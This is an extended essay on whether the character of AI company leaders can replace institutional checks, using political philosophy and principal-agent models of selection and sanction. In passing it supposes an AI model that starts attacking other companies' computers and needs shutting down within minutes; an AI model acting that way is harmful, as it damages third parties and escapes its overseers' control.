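Thompson does not think a good president has to be a good person in every respect. In the American presidential election of 1884, James Blaine had profited corruptly from public office but seemed an admirable husband and father. Grover Cleveland had an excellent public record but had fathered an illegitimate child. One of Cleveland's supporters proposed electing Cleveland and returning Blaine to private life, since each man was well suited to that role. Thompson adds that most of the leading Watergate conspirators led impeccable private lives. He concludes that people can have some virtues without the others.

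He would require "constitutional character", a disposition to act, and to motivate others to act, according to the principles of the democratic process. It includes respect for rights and due process, a sense of responsibility, tolerance of opponents and willingness to justify decisions. He puts candour first, because without it citizens cannot tell whether a president has the other traits. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2024) similarly argues that courts and Congress should consider a president's "executive virtues" when they apply constitutional law.

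These are role virtues, traits that matter because of the office held. But some roles are bad. A Mafia hit man's role may require him to murder informers, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, this is hardly a moral duty. Serving an institution is a virtue only if the institution deserves it. This condition matters more for a company than for a democracy. A chief executive might be candid with a board of investors while helping them hide a danger from everyone else. When a technology threatens outsiders, a leader must also be candid with regulators or others who answer to the public.

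### Four role virtues

A list of traits for technology leaders can start from what an institutional check needs to work. Overseers have to know what is happening, and their decisions have to prevail. Someone has to halt a dangerous project if the overseers have not yet had time to act. After an accident, people have to find out what went wrong. Each of these depends partly on a trait of the leader.

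Overseers can know what is happening only if the leader is candid with them. A candid leader can keep secrets, as long as they admit that the secrets exist. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment, for example, came with a notice that evidence was missing. But candour requires more than not lying. In 1986, Ronald Reagan denied that his administration had traded weapons for hostages, and Thompson thinks he was probably sincere. Reagan's failure was to allow or even create conditions in which his subordinates lied. A laboratory head who punishes researchers for bringing bad news can similarly mislead a regulator without lying.

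A leader also has to be willing to be overruled. Thompson criticises presidents who sign a law and attach a statement suggesting that they will not enforce it. The corporate equivalent is a chief executive who accepts the board's decision and then tells her staff to work around it. Overseers are sometimes wrong, and she may have better judgment than they do, but she can still argue, appeal or resign. She should also refuse to do something monstrous. That could mean declining to build a system that the board wants, but it does not justify secretly building one that the board has forbidden.

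Willingness to stop matters because a leader often sees a danger before anybody else. Thompson considers constancy an overrated virtue, since steadfastness easily turns into stubbornness when the evidence changes. A leader who is too quick to stop will achieve little, so the trait cannot just be caution. One reasonable sign of willingness to stop is that a leader can say in advance which test result would make her halt a project, and then halts it when that result arrives.

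Finally, a leader should take responsibility for harm that happens under her. Saying "I take full responsibility" is often a way to avoid doing so. After the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, Kennedy claimed sole responsibility in public while blaming nearly everyone else in private, and Thompson argues that Kennedy's public statement cut short any inquiry into the other officials. Actually taking responsibility involves consequences, such as dismissals, an independent investigation and reforms. A leader is also responsible for harm caused by her negligence or misplaced trust in friends, even if she never intended it.

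### The sincere fanatic

Sincerity and strong conviction are not on this list, although people often admire them in founders. Weber observed that political enemies can all claim noble aims with complete sincerity. He also saw that people with pure aims easily turn to force. Those who had just preached love against violence would call for one last violent act to end all violence, much as officers told their soldiers before every offensive that it would be the last.

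A laboratory head might believe that AI will cure most diseases, so that every month of delay kills people. If she had given away a fortune and would go to prison for this belief, a test of sincerity and conviction would rate her very highly. But it would rate a man just as highly if he believed that AI would destroy humanity unless he personally controlled it. Their sacrifices would not show that their beliefs were right. The Russian terrorists in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, which Walzer discusses, kill and then die willingly on the scaffold, which proves only that they are sincere.

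Both leaders would probably fail a test of the role virtues. With so much at stake, deceiving a board would seem to them a minor wrong, and no test result would seem a good enough reason to stop. But a patient fanatic could pass the virtues test for years if her overseers happened to agree with her. The most useful evidence therefore comes from disagreements. A leader who lost an argument she cared about and then carried out the decision honestly has shown that she can accept being overruled, which a declaration of principle can't show.

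Excluding fanatics this way has a drawback, because some people who defied their overseers were right. A leader with no convictions would be no safer, since she would have little reason to keep a safety promise once keeping it required a sacrifice. Weber himself was moved by the mature person who feels responsible for the consequences and still reaches a point of saying, "Here I stand; I can do no other." A leader with the role virtues can take such a stand by refusing or resigning openly, but not by pretending to agree and then getting her way in secret.

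### When private conduct matters

Thompson accepts that some private wrongs affect public duties. Deceit, coercion and exposure to blackmail bear directly on the virtues a leader's role requires, but whether private misconduct in general predicts professional misconduct is an empirical question.

An affair alone is weak evidence of whether an executive would hide a test result from a regulator. Forging documents in a divorce is stronger evidence, and so is ordering employees to lie about the affair, because the executive is already using the methods that would defeat oversight. Coercion matters for a similar reason, since an executive who threatens a former partner into silence may well do the same to an engineer who wants to report a fault.

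Blackmail is different because the victim may have done nothing wrong. For example, a gay official may be vulnerable to it in a country that persecutes gay people. The danger comes from the secrecy, so confiding in a trustworthy security officer may reduce the risk without anyone losing a job. Cleveland had to acknowledge his child publicly, which at least meant that nobody could threaten to reveal the child's existence. Investigators should look only for information that bears on the office and keep as little of it as they can, because a blackmailer could exploit a file of executives' secrets.

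## The case for institutions that do not rely on good leaders

The most familiar reason for wanting institutional checks is that even the most careful investigators will sometimes approve the wrong person. Other reasons are that good leaders make mistakes, that people who depend on a kind ruler are still in his power, and that nobody gave technology leaders the right to decide for everyone else. A perfect test of character would greatly weaken the first reason and somewhat weaken the second, but it would leave the last two as strong as before.

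### Treating everyone as a knave

The first reason appears in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), where the Scottish philosopher David Hume reports a maxim of political writers that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man to be a knave who cares only for his private interest. They said that a constitution that relies on the goodwill of rulers offers no security at all. Hume accepted the maxim but found it strange that a maxim "should be true in politics, which is false in fact". Alexander Hamilton later borrowed the maxim from Hume's essay.

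His explanation is that people behave worse in groups. Concern for honour restrains someone acting alone, but a party member can count on his own side to approve of whatever helps it, and he soon learns to despise his opponents' complaints. Voting makes this worse. If self-interest sways 51 senators out of 100, the whole senate acts on it, whatever the other 49 want. Similarly, a researcher at an AI company who would never lie for money might soften a safety report because her colleagues, who all believe in the company's mission, would thank her for it. Testing each employee's character separately could miss this.

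Hume also thought character was harder to ignore when one person held the power. The members of a large assembly are probably about as able and virtuous as those of any other, so a designer can plan for the average. A king or minister may have much more or less ambition, courage and ability than the last one, and the same powers can be too great for one and too small for another. Most companies are like monarchies in this respect.

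In *Federalist 51* (1788), Madison proposed a design for government based on suspicion of rulers. Each branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and should not control their pay. Each official should also have the legal means and a personal motive to resist the other branches, so that even a vain official protects the public by defending the powers of his own office. A chief executive who picks the company's directors and sets their pay has removed the protections on appointment and pay. Madison made an exception to the appointment rule for judges, because they need special qualifications and, once appointed for life, soon stop feeling dependent on whoever chose them.

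In Federalist No. 51, James Madison worried that an executive with an absolute veto might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it treacherously on extraordinary ones. The same two problems would arise with a safety officer who could block any release of an AI model.

Immanuel Kant argued in *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, a supplement to his 1795 essay on peace, that even a "race of devils" could organise a state, provided they were intelligent. He was answering the many people who thought that a republic would need a nation of angels. Each devil needs general laws for its own preservation but secretly wants to exempt itself from them. The task is to set their selfish aims against each other so that, without any moral improvement, they behave in public as if they had no such aims.

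Kant's solution works only while the devils need each other. A leader with the loyal AI workforce that Davidson and colleagues fear might need nobody, in which case self-interest would no longer keep him within the law. Checks that rely on self-interest are therefore much easier to establish before one party gets far ahead.

Getting better at judging character would weaken the argument less for positions where a knave could do more damage. Suppose a check imposes one unit of delay and expense on society and halves the damage a knave would do. If a knave would do 40 units of damage, the check saves 20, so it is worth having when the chance of a knave is above 1 in 20. A character test that cut the chance from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 would mean the check was no longer worth having. But if a knave would do 1,000 units of damage, the check is worth having whenever the chance is above 1 in 500, so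 it would still be well worth having after the same test. The numbers are invented, but they show why someone might reasonably trust a good character reference for a shop manager and not for the head of an AI laboratory.

### Honest mistakes

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper asked how people can organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He preferred this to Plato's question, "Who should rule?", which he argued invites answers such as "the wise" or "the best" that make limits on the ruler's power seem unnecessary. Popper thought that rulers had rarely been above average, either morally or intellectually, and that people should try to get the best rulers but prepare for the worst. He considered a government democratic if citizens could remove it without bloodshed.

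Unlike the knave maxim, this argument covers leaders who mean well. An honest person can be wrong about whether a reactor design is safe. Somebody has to notice the error, feel free to point it out, and have the power to reverse the decision. Even a perfect test of honesty would do little to reduce that need. One for practical wisdom would help more, although Vallor's point about unforeseeable technology applies to wise people too.

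Popper's approach is weakest where a mistake cannot be undone. He favoured small reforms whose results people could observe before going further, and releasing an AI model in stages fits that method. Popper's method fits less well if the first serious failure could be a catastrophe, because checks made beforehand then have to rely on forecasts.

Popper's aim is also in some tension with Madison's. The University of Louisville's *On the Separation of Powers and Checks and Balances* describes an argument that a simpler government would be more effective because the public would know whom to hold accountable. When rival institutions share power, each can blame the others. If an AI model causes a disaster after a safety team, a board, an auditor and a regulator have all approved it, it may be hard to know whom to dismiss. Dividing power to make it harder for a knave to act alone can therefore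 also help an incompetent person keep their job. Requiring each body to record what it approved, and on what evidence, would help show who was responsible.

### The kindly master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave is unfree even if his master is so kind that he never gives an unwelcome order. The master could interfere whenever he liked, so the slave has to watch his moods and stay in his favour. Pettit calls this domination, which means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, even if that person never uses it. He therefore rejects the view that freedom just means that nobody interferes. On that view, the slave would be free for as long as his master stayed kind.

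In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit takes an example from Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald, a banker, adores his wife Nora and lets her do almost anything she wants. But the law of the time allows him to forbid nearly all of it. Torvald could become a much better man without making Nora any less dependent on him. Pettit thinks she would need laws and customs that gave her choices Torvald could not take away.

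Ukraine's dependence on Starlink, the satellite internet service that Musk controls, is a modern example. Critics accuse Musk of hampering the country's defence by giving it access only some of the time. Pettit's complaint would apply even if Musk had never restricted the service, since Ukrainian commanders would still have a strong reason not to offend him. A second supplier or a contract that a court could enforce would reduce that dependence, but a more generous owner would not.

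The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer objects to this way of thinking about freedom. He imagines a giant who is strong and clever enough to rule a community, but who hates the idea and goes to live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks that if there is practically no chance the giant will interfere, the community's members are about as free as they would be without him.

Kramer has a point, because villagers who knew that the giant was harmless would have no reason to flatter him or watch his moods, and much of what makes dependence unpleasant would disappear. But they would still have no right to be left alone, and would depend on the giant's preference for leaving them alone. People who care about having that right will think Pettit's argument holds even if everyone is certain that the giant is virtuous, while others will think there is nothing left to object to. Kramer's example is also easier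 to accept because the giant keeps away from the village, whereas technology leaders generally don't keep away from the people they have power over.

If Pettit is right, unchecked power is unacceptable however virtuous the leader. But a leader under proper checks could still decide badly, and character could still be a reasonable way to choose between candidates.

### Nobody authorised them

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the American philosopher David Estlund argues that someone can be correct about what a society should do and still have no right to rule it. Similarly, a doctor who knows far better than her patient which treatment would work still needs the patient's consent to operate. Amodei conceded this point when he said that nobody had elected him.

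Pettit's complaint is about domination, which is a separate problem from lack of authorisation. If voters elected a dictator and abolished the courts, they would have authorised him, but he would dominate them. A panel of unelected scientists might work under such strict judicial review that it dominated nobody. It would still be fair to ask who gave the panel the right to decide how much risk a country should accept.

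Defenders of private companies can reply that nobody votes for the head of a shoe company either, since investors choose the managers and customers choose the shoes. But investors and customers can consent only for themselves. If an AI model helps an attacker shut down a hospital, the patients may never have bought anything from the company that made it. Imposing a risk on strangers can be acceptable without their individual consent. Drivers do it every day, under licences, speed limits and insurance rules that legislatures have approved. Similarly, a public body could meet the demand for legitimacy by setting the terms on which companies may build dangerous systems, without voters having to elect chief executives.

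If legislators know what is going on and do not forbid the work, it is reasonable to say they have permitted it. That argument is much less convincing when companies keep their most powerful models and much of the evidence about them secret.

Some philosophers, such as Richard Arneson, think that the right to rule depends on results. On their view, if an unelected ruler governed better than anyone else could, people would have no separate complaint that they hadn't authorised him. Anyone who agrees must rest the case for these institutions mainly on the arguments about knaves and mistakes. But people disagree about what counts as a good result, for instance whether faster medical progress is worth the loss of millions of jobs. Even if a leader is virtuous, it does not follow that his answer should bind people who reasonably prefer another.

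### The pope and the columnist

Two public statements in 2026 asked for more control over AI leaders. The first was *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching) by Pope Leo XIV. According to the Vatican, he signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, which dealt with workers and capital in the industrial age, and it was published ten days later. In passages quoted in a critical PJ Media column, Leo argues that AI systems have no moral conscience and bear no responsibility for consequences, and he objects that a few people still control data, computing power and influence over regulation. He says that the Church values democracy insofar as it lets citizens take part, replace their leaders peacefully and prevent small elites from monopolising power. The point about peaceful replacement is close to Popper's. Leo also wants international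 organisations, particularly the United Nations, to help negotiate shared rules on digital technology, and he wants politicians, labour organisations, businesses and scientists to cooperate.

The columnist agrees that technology companies should answer to a higher authority, but asks how democratic most international organisations are by Leo's own standard. A UN agency might check the companies effectively, but ordinary voters could not dismiss its officials. The columnist proposes a strong president with the authority of a national election, who can act quickly and speak with one voice. This would provide authorisation and speed, but it would also give one person more power, and Hume thought that character varied most in that situation.

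One reason to worry about this solution is that an elected official who oversees an industry can have a large personal interest in it. In a November column reprinted by DT Next, the American columnist David French cites a report that Donald Trump's stake in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, grew from between $615,000 and $1.3 million at the end of 2024 to between $13 million and $62 million in 2026.

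French asks readers to imagine the start of the Cold War with the nuclear arsenal under the total control of the heads of Lockheed, Boeing and two other arms companies. He points out that even the people who built the most powerful nuclear weapons had no authority to use them. The comparison is imperfect, since an AI model is not a warhead and the American government has already restricted some models. But it makes clear that he finds it intolerable for people "we did not elect and cannot trust" to own the possible means of destruction.

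These are separate complaints. Better leaders would answer the complaint about trust, and French spends much of the column on the alleged misconduct of particular executives. But he also says he has met many good and wise people in the industry, and nobody elected them either. His demand for democratic control would therefore stand even if they ran every company.

Besides new laws, French wants a culture that values wisdom and morality above power and intelligence, and that stops treating brilliant inventors as gurus. Such a culture could work as an informal character criterion. If investors, employees and voters admired honest leaders more than daring ones, dishonest leaders would find it harder to attract money and staff, even without an official test. But nobody knows how to create such a culture quickly, whereas a legislature can pass a law in a few months if it wants to.

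### Checks need honest people

Institutions still depend partly on character, because people run them. An inspector may take a bribe, and a director may vote with a friend to avoid an argument. Popper himself compared institutions to fortresses, which need a good garrison as well as a good design.

In his essay, Hume advises constitution-makers to assume that everyone is a knave, but his explanation of how the British constitution survives relies partly on members of the House of Commons who are not. He thought the Commons had enough power to absorb the rest of the constitution, since it controlled the money and the king's right to refuse a law had become little more than a formality. In his view, it did not do so because the Crown had many offices to give away, so most members would do better individually if the old balance survived. Even so, he thought the Crown needed the help of "the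 honest and disinterested part of the house".

At the Virginia ratifying convention on 20 June 1788, four months after *Federalist 51*, Madison said that he relied on the people having enough virtue and intelligence to choose virtuous and wise representatives. If they had none, he said, "No theoretical checks — no form of government can render us secure." This agrees with *Federalist 57*, but he added that he placed his confidence in the people who would choose the rulers, not in the rulers themselves. Patrick Henry, who opposed the new constitution, had told the same convention two weeks earlier that suspicion is a virtue when it protects the public good. A public with the virtue and intelligence Madison relied on and the suspicion Henry praised would choose its leaders carefully and keep watching them afterwards.

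It usually takes less virtue to serve as a check on power than to use unchecked power well. An auditor has to report what she finds, even when her client would prefer otherwise. This takes some courage, but many people manage it. A ruler with no one above him has to resist every temptation his position offers, for as long as he holds it.

Good institutions may also make virtue easier. Kant observes in *Perpetual Peace* that most people believe they would respect the law if they could be sure that others would too, and that a government which enforces the law gives them some of that assurance. A laboratory head might be glad to delay a risky model if a regulator made her competitors wait as well. But controls can also weaken the moral motives they were meant to support, an effect known as crowding out. Kant also thought that somebody must first want better institutions. His "moral politician"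 accepts a duty to repair defects in the constitution, even against his own interests, but does not abolish the old arrangements before better ones are ready.

### Who guards the guardians?

If leaders need overseers because they are only human, the overseers seem to need overseers too, and so on without end. Kant argued in his *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) that a human being living among others needs a master, because he will abuse his freedom if he can, but that the master has to be another human being, who also needs a master. Electing a group instead of a single ruler does not help if nobody has authority over the group. Kant concluded that a complete solution was impossible, since nobody can build anything perfectly straight from wood as crooked as humanity. Even an approximate solution would require a correct idea of a possible constitution,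 long experience and the goodwill to accept it.

The regress of guardians assumes that oversight is a chain, in which each guardian watches the one below and nobody watches the one at the top. Dividing power makes oversight more like a circle, so nobody has to be perfectly trustworthy because nobody has the final say on everything. A court can overrule a regulator, a legislature can change the law that the court applies, and voters can replace the legislators.

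Suppose that three bodies must all approve a dangerous project, and that each would wrongly approve it one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will wrongly approve it only one time in a thousand, whereas a single leader with the same error rate would do so one time in ten. But if each body also wrongly rejects a good project one time in ten, about 27 percent of good projects will be rejected. That loss may be acceptable when deciding whether to release a powerful AI model, but requiring three approvals to switch one off in an emergency would make no sense, because it would be safer to let any one of the three bodies act alone.

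The calculation depends heavily on the three bodies being independent of one another. If one founder appoints them all, or the same investors pay them, they may fail together, and the risk could be nearly as high as with one guardian. That is why Madison cared so much about appointments and pay. He also rejected protecting minorities through an authority independent of society. He called this "but a precarious security" because such an authority might side with an unjust majority or turn against everyone.

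Even when formal arrangements divide power well, everyone still depends on other people's restraint. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that Pettit's theory cannot avoid this dependence, because enough people acting together could overpower any individual or court. This seems to rule out perfect freedom from domination. But millions of people would find it much harder to conspire than five directors would, and they can protect each other from a leader only if they know what he is doing.

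## How selecting good people and controlling them interact

A board can get good conduct from a chief executive by choosing someone who already wants to act well, which political scientists call selection. It can also reward or punish whoever holds the post, which they call sanction. Madison wanted to use both, but a board that chose someone for her good character may be reluctant to punish her later, and close control can weaken the motives that made her worth choosing.

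### Principals, agents and types

Economists treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent who knows things the principal does not to make decisions on its behalf. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, first published in 1999, Fearon (2012) calls one person accountable to another if it is understood that she is obliged to act for him in some way, and if formal or informal rules let him reward or punish her for how she does it. By this definition, a chief executive is accountable to her board, and the board to its shareholders. The people who live near her laboratory usually have no such power over her, so she is not accountable to them unless a regulator or a court acts for them.

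The principal cannot see everything the agent does or what kind of person she is. Formal models usually simplify character by assuming only two types: a good agent, who would act well even if nobody could punish her, and a bad one, who acts well only when it benefits her. Real people do not divide so neatly, but the simplification helps show why a good record is hard to interpret. If a laboratory has gone five years without an accident, its head may be a good leader or a bad one who feared dismissal, and she may also just have been lucky.

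### Threats that a board will not carry out

If all the candidates to run a laboratory are equally tempted to cut corners, the board loses nothing by replacing one with another. It can therefore credibly threaten to dismiss anyone whose laboratory has a serious accident, so the head takes care.

Now suppose that some candidates are better than others. After an accident, the board must judge whether the present head is still likely to be better than her replacement. If she is, a forward-looking board will keep her, because dismissing her would make the future worse without undoing the accident. She can predict this, so the threat of dismissal deters her less. This is Fearon's central result, applied to a company instead of an electorate. Even small differences between candidates lead forward-looking voters to focus on choosing the better one, although they might do better if they could commit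 to punishing bad results. The threat of losing office still has some effect, because a bad politician has a reason to look like a good one. But voters cannot set the standard for re-election at the level that would produce the most effort.

Fearon thought selection was also the more realistic description of what voters do, since they can observe so little of what politicians do and candidates differ in ways that voters can partly detect. Meirowitz (2003), in *Accountability and representation in repeated elections with uncertain policy constraints*, disagrees. He considers two parties that want different things, such as privacy and security, and a voter who wants some of both. Only the party in office knows how much privacy must be given up for a given gain in security. His real-world example is Michael Bloomberg's budget for New York in 2002, which voters could not easily judge because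 they did not know whether the city's finances required it or Bloomberg preferred it.

In this model, the voter does badly if she always elects the party whose aims are closest to her own. She does better if she makes re-election depend on the policies each party chooses, with a different standard for each party. The right standards make both parties equally useful to her, so she loses nothing by carrying out a threat to vote one out. This removes Fearon's difficulty. Her control is still only partial, because a party can sometimes favour its own aims and still be re-elected. The head of an AI company has a similar advantage over her board, since she knows much better than the directors how much another month of testing would improve safety. Appointing someone with the right priorities helps, but the board still needs a way to respond when her reason for skipping that month seems self-serving.

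### Dismissal for dishonesty

Another reply to Fearon is more direct and more useful for a character criterion. His difficulty is greatest when the quality that makes a leader worth keeping has nothing to do with what she did wrong. If a brilliant engineer hides a fault from her board, for example, the company loses her talent if the board dismisses her. But Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu point out in *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability* (2019) that selecting good leaders and punishing bad conduct are fully consistent when types of leader differ in whether they can be tempted at all. A leader who gives in to temptation is then probably the wrong type. Dismissing her both punishes the act and improves the average quality of whoever holds the post, so the board has no reason to back down from doing it.

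A board should find it easier to enforce a rule against deceiving it than a rule against bad results, because bad results can happen to any leader. A talented but dishonest leader is a harder case, because a board that depends on her talent will be tempted to forgive her deception. The board could guard against this by writing automatic dismissal for deception into her contract, or by leaving the decision to a regulator who gains nothing from her talent.

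Aruoba and colleagues also estimated how much selection and sanction each contribute in practice, using data on American governors limited to two terms. They measured performance by job approval ratings and assumed that good governors always work hard, while bad ones do so only if it helps them win re-election. By their estimate, 52 percent of governors were good. The prospect of a second term led 27 percent of the bad ones to work hard in their first, which raised the share of all first-term governors working hard by 13 percentage points. Allowing a second term improved voters' welfare by 4.2 percent compared with a one-term limit. About two-thirds of this gain came from disciplining bad governors, and the rest from good governors being more likely to win re-election.

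Selection worked less well than it could have because voters re-elected some bad governors who had imitated good ones, and who stopped trying once they could not run again. Without this imitation, the benefit from selection would have been about as large as the benefit from discipline. A technology leader who expects to become too powerful to dismiss is in much the same position as a governor with one more election to win, so her good behaviour up to that point is weak evidence of how she will behave afterwards.

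Better information alone is also estimated to help little. If voters could observe effort perfectly, only 42 percent of bad governors would work hard in their first term, and welfare would rise by another 0.5 percent, because luck decides so many elections. If voters could see effort and luck played no part, all the bad governors would work hard and the gain would be 4.8 percent. Information about a leader is much more useful when it reliably affects whether she keeps her job. Publishing safety reports may do little if nobody who reads them can remove the leader.

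These figures come from a model with two types of governor and from approval ratings, which measure popularity as well as performance. They also concern ordinary effort in office. A governor who makes little effort in his second term does limited damage, and voters can elect someone else four years later.

### When good behaviour is uninformative

Strict accountability can make it harder to learn who is good even if nobody is pretending to be good. *Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) models politicians who do not know their own quality and therefore all make the same effort. Voters see only the results, which depend on effort, quality and chance. Whether stricter accountability hides quality depends on whether extra effort improves results more for good politicians or for bad ones.

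For example, suppose that with little outside pressure, laboratories score 8 for safety under a high-quality leader and 3 under a low-quality one. Pressure to work harder raises the scores to 9 and 7. Both laboratories are safer, but the gap has shrunk from 5 points to 2, which bad luck could easily hide. Ashworth and colleagues would call effort and quality substitutes here. If pressure had instead raised the scores to 14 and 5, effort and quality would be complements, and the wider gap would make the better leader easier to identify. The scores are invented, but the general result is that voters face a trade-off between accountability and selection only when effort and quality are substitutes. Stricter accountability can then leave voters worse off overall.

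They give the example of a politician who has to monitor civil servants. Extra monitoring matters most when she gets on badly with them, because she can't rely on a good relationship to keep them in line. When her job is to design an ambitious reform, extra effort matters most if the civil servants will work hard for her. Safety checklists are probably similar to monitoring, because they help a careless leader more than a careful one. They are still worth having, but a board should be cautious about promoting someone from a post with strict checklists to one with wide discretion, because her excellent record may mostly show that the checklists worked.

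### When to rely on selection

The political theorist Jane Mansbridge thinks that the modern demand for accountability and transparency relies too heavily on the assumption that representatives and the people they represent want different things. In *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (Mansbridge, 2008), she argues that voters can often do better by choosing someone who already shares their aims. If the candidate also has a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty, voters can put relatively little effort into monitoring her. The more likely she is to share their aims, the more of their effort should go into choosing well at the start.

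Mansbridge still wants voters to follow what a representative does after the election. Under the selection model, the representative owes them an account of what she did and why, and a chance to discuss it with her. But voters do not rely mainly on the threat of removing her.

According to Mansbridge, selection is efficient when agents face unpredictable decisions, are hard to monitor and need to act flexibly. Technology leaders do face unpredictable decisions, as Vallor's point about unforeseeable technology implies.

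These leaders are also hard to monitor, partly by choice, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's report show. A regulator with a right to enter the laboratory and read its records could monitor them much more easily. It would be odd to let a company keep its evidence secret and then accept the secrecy as a reason to trust whoever runs it.

Some decisions require more flexibility than others. If a model starts attacking other companies' computers, someone has to shut it down within minutes. Releasing a new model or building an enormous data centre takes months of preparation, which leaves plenty of time to get a second person's approval. Waiting can put a company at a disadvantage when competitors are close behind, but it is still possible. Mansbridge's argument therefore supports choosing leaders carefully for the decisions they must make quickly and alone, and is much weaker for the largest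 decisions, which are usually slow.

Her argument also assumes that the leader shares the principal's aims and has a reputation the principal can check. Founders and investors choose most technology leaders, so a leader's aims are more likely to match theirs than the public's. Secrecy makes a leader's reputation hard to check. When leaders are hard to monitor, there is more reason to want one who needs no monitoring, but such a leader is also harder to find.

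Finally, Mansbridge is concerned with efficiency. Trusting a good member of parliament saves the cost of supervising her, and if the voters have misjudged her, they lose a few years of good representation. When someone could cause a catastrophe, the money saved on auditors is tiny compared with the harm that could follow from misjudging them.

### An illustrative model

A simple model can show how better selection compares with a prior check, and what happens when one of them affects the other. Suppose that:

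- p is the share of leaders who are good;
- q is the chance that a bad leader attempts a disastrous act;
- e is the chance that a good leader attempts one, for instance by honest mistake;
- k is the chance that a prior check stops the attempt.

The risk of disaster from one leader is then:

Risk = (1 − k)[(1 − p)q + pe]

The part in square brackets is the chance that anyone attempts a disastrous act, and multiplying it by (1 − k) gives the chance that such an attempt is made and nobody stops it. In the table, q is 20 percent and e is 2 percent. All the numbers are made up, since nobody has measured these quantities.

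| Situation | Good leaders (p) | Attempts stopped (k) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 90% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Better selection alone | 95% | 0% | 2.9% |
| Prior check alone | 90% | 50% | 1.9% |
| Both | 95% | 50% | 1.45% |
| Both, but trust weakens the check | 95% | 20% | 2.3% |

In this example, better selection halves the number of bad leaders but reduces the risk by only about a quarter. Each good leader is a tenth as dangerous as a bad one, but good leaders are so common that they account for nearly half of the original risk. Even perfect selection would leave a risk of 2 percent, slightly more than the risk that remains with the check alone.

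This result depends heavily on e, the rate at which good leaders attempt a disastrous act. If e were only 0.2 percent, perfect selection would reduce the risk to 0.2 percent, while the check alone would leave about 1.1 percent. Someone who thinks catastrophes come mostly from malice will therefore trust selection more than someone who thinks they come mostly from honest error, though no one can select leaders perfectly.

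None of the combinations in the table is very reassuring. If ten leaders each posed an independent risk of 3.8 percent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 32 percent. With better selection and the check, the chance would still be about 14 percent.

The model also assumes that the check stops good and bad leaders' attempts equally often, which is probably wrong. A good leader about to make a terrible mistake will usually answer the reviewers' questions honestly, whereas a bad one may hide the evidence. Suppose the check stops 80 percent of good leaders' attempts but only 20 percent of bad leaders' attempts. With 90 percent good leaders, the risk is about 2.0 percent, close to the earlier 1.9 percent. Raising the share of good leaders to 95 percent now reduces the risk to about 1.2 percent, whereas before it fell only to 1.45 percent. Selection is therefore more valuable when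 the check depends on leaders' honesty, and it matters most to keep out people who would deceive the reviewers.

### Why the model leaves out punishment

The formula does not include punishment after a disaster. Elections can work as sanctions because voters survive a bad term, learn from it and choose someone else. If the harm is irreversible, dismissing the leader does not undo it.

The threat of punishment could still reduce q, since some bad leaders will hold back if they expect to go to prison. But a leader who plans to seize power does not expect to face a court, and a fanatic may not care. Punishment also cannot grow with the harm, because a court can take away only one person's liberty and fortune, whether she has killed a hundred people or ten million. The threat does even less to reduce e, because an honest leader making a terrible mistake does not think she is doing anything punishable,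 although it may make her check her work more carefully.

Sanctions are much more useful against the small offences that come before a large one. A board that dismisses a chief executive for skipping a required test, before anybody is hurt, punishes her for that offence and prevents her from committing the next. In the formula, this policy would raise k.

### How trust can weaken a check

In the last row of the table, people trust the better-screened leaders more and let the check weaken until it stops only 20 percent of attempts. The risk is then 2.3 percent, which is higher than with the original check and no improvement in selection. In this example, better selection raises the overall risk if the check ends up stopping fewer than about 34 percent of attempts.

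In *Candidate traits in elections*, Schnakenberg (2019) found a closely related effect in a formal model of two elections. Voters can see traits, such as job qualifications, that imperfectly indicate which candidates are good. Choosing a candidate with good traits helps with selection, but it can reduce accountability, because voters cannot commit to throwing out a politician with good traits who produces bad outcomes. Voters may therefore sometimes choose a candidate who they think is less likely to be competent, because they know they can hold her to a stricter standard.

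A hypothetical example shows why the voters, or a board, would be so forgiving. Suppose a laboratory has a near-accident in 10 percent of years under a good leader and in 40 percent under a bad one. The board appoints an ordinary candidate who has a 90 percent chance of being good. If there is a near-accident in her first year, that chance falls to about 69 percent, so the board should replace her with another ordinary candidate. If she had instead passed a demanding character test that made her 99 percent likely to be good, the same near-accident would lower the chance only to about 96 percent. The board should then keep her because she is still more likely to be good than an ordinary replacement, which means that the few bad leaders who pass the test are less likely to be dismissed than bad leaders who never took it.

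The board reasons correctly from the evidence it has, so telling the directors to be less naive would not help. But in this example the problem disappears if the replacement has passed the same test, because 99 percent is better than 96. A company that screens its chief executive should therefore keep equally well-screened successors ready, which would also make it harder for her to claim that nobody else could do the job.

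Schnakenberg's result concerns dismissal after a bad outcome, whereas k in the illustrative model represents a check made beforehand. The same reasoning could still weaken a prior check. A reviewer who hears that a chief executive passed a rigorous integrity test has less reason to suspect her reassuring report, and may approve it without asking for the raw data. The reviewer saves time and avoids an argument, while other people bear most of the extra risk. To prevent this, a regulator could fix the required tests and staffing before anyone knows who will hold the post, and withhold the character test results from the reviewers.

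A board with a good safety check might make the opposite mistake and choose leaders less carefully. In the illustrative model, though, the share of good leaders would have to fall from 90 percent to about 69 percent before a check that stops half of all attempts did more harm than good. The check can make up for quite a lot of carelessness in choosing leaders because it applies to all of them, good or bad.

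### Fines that become prices

We have assumed so far that good leaders behave the same way whether or not anyone controls them. Experiments on crowding out, in which incentives or controls weaken moral motives, cast doubt on this assumption.

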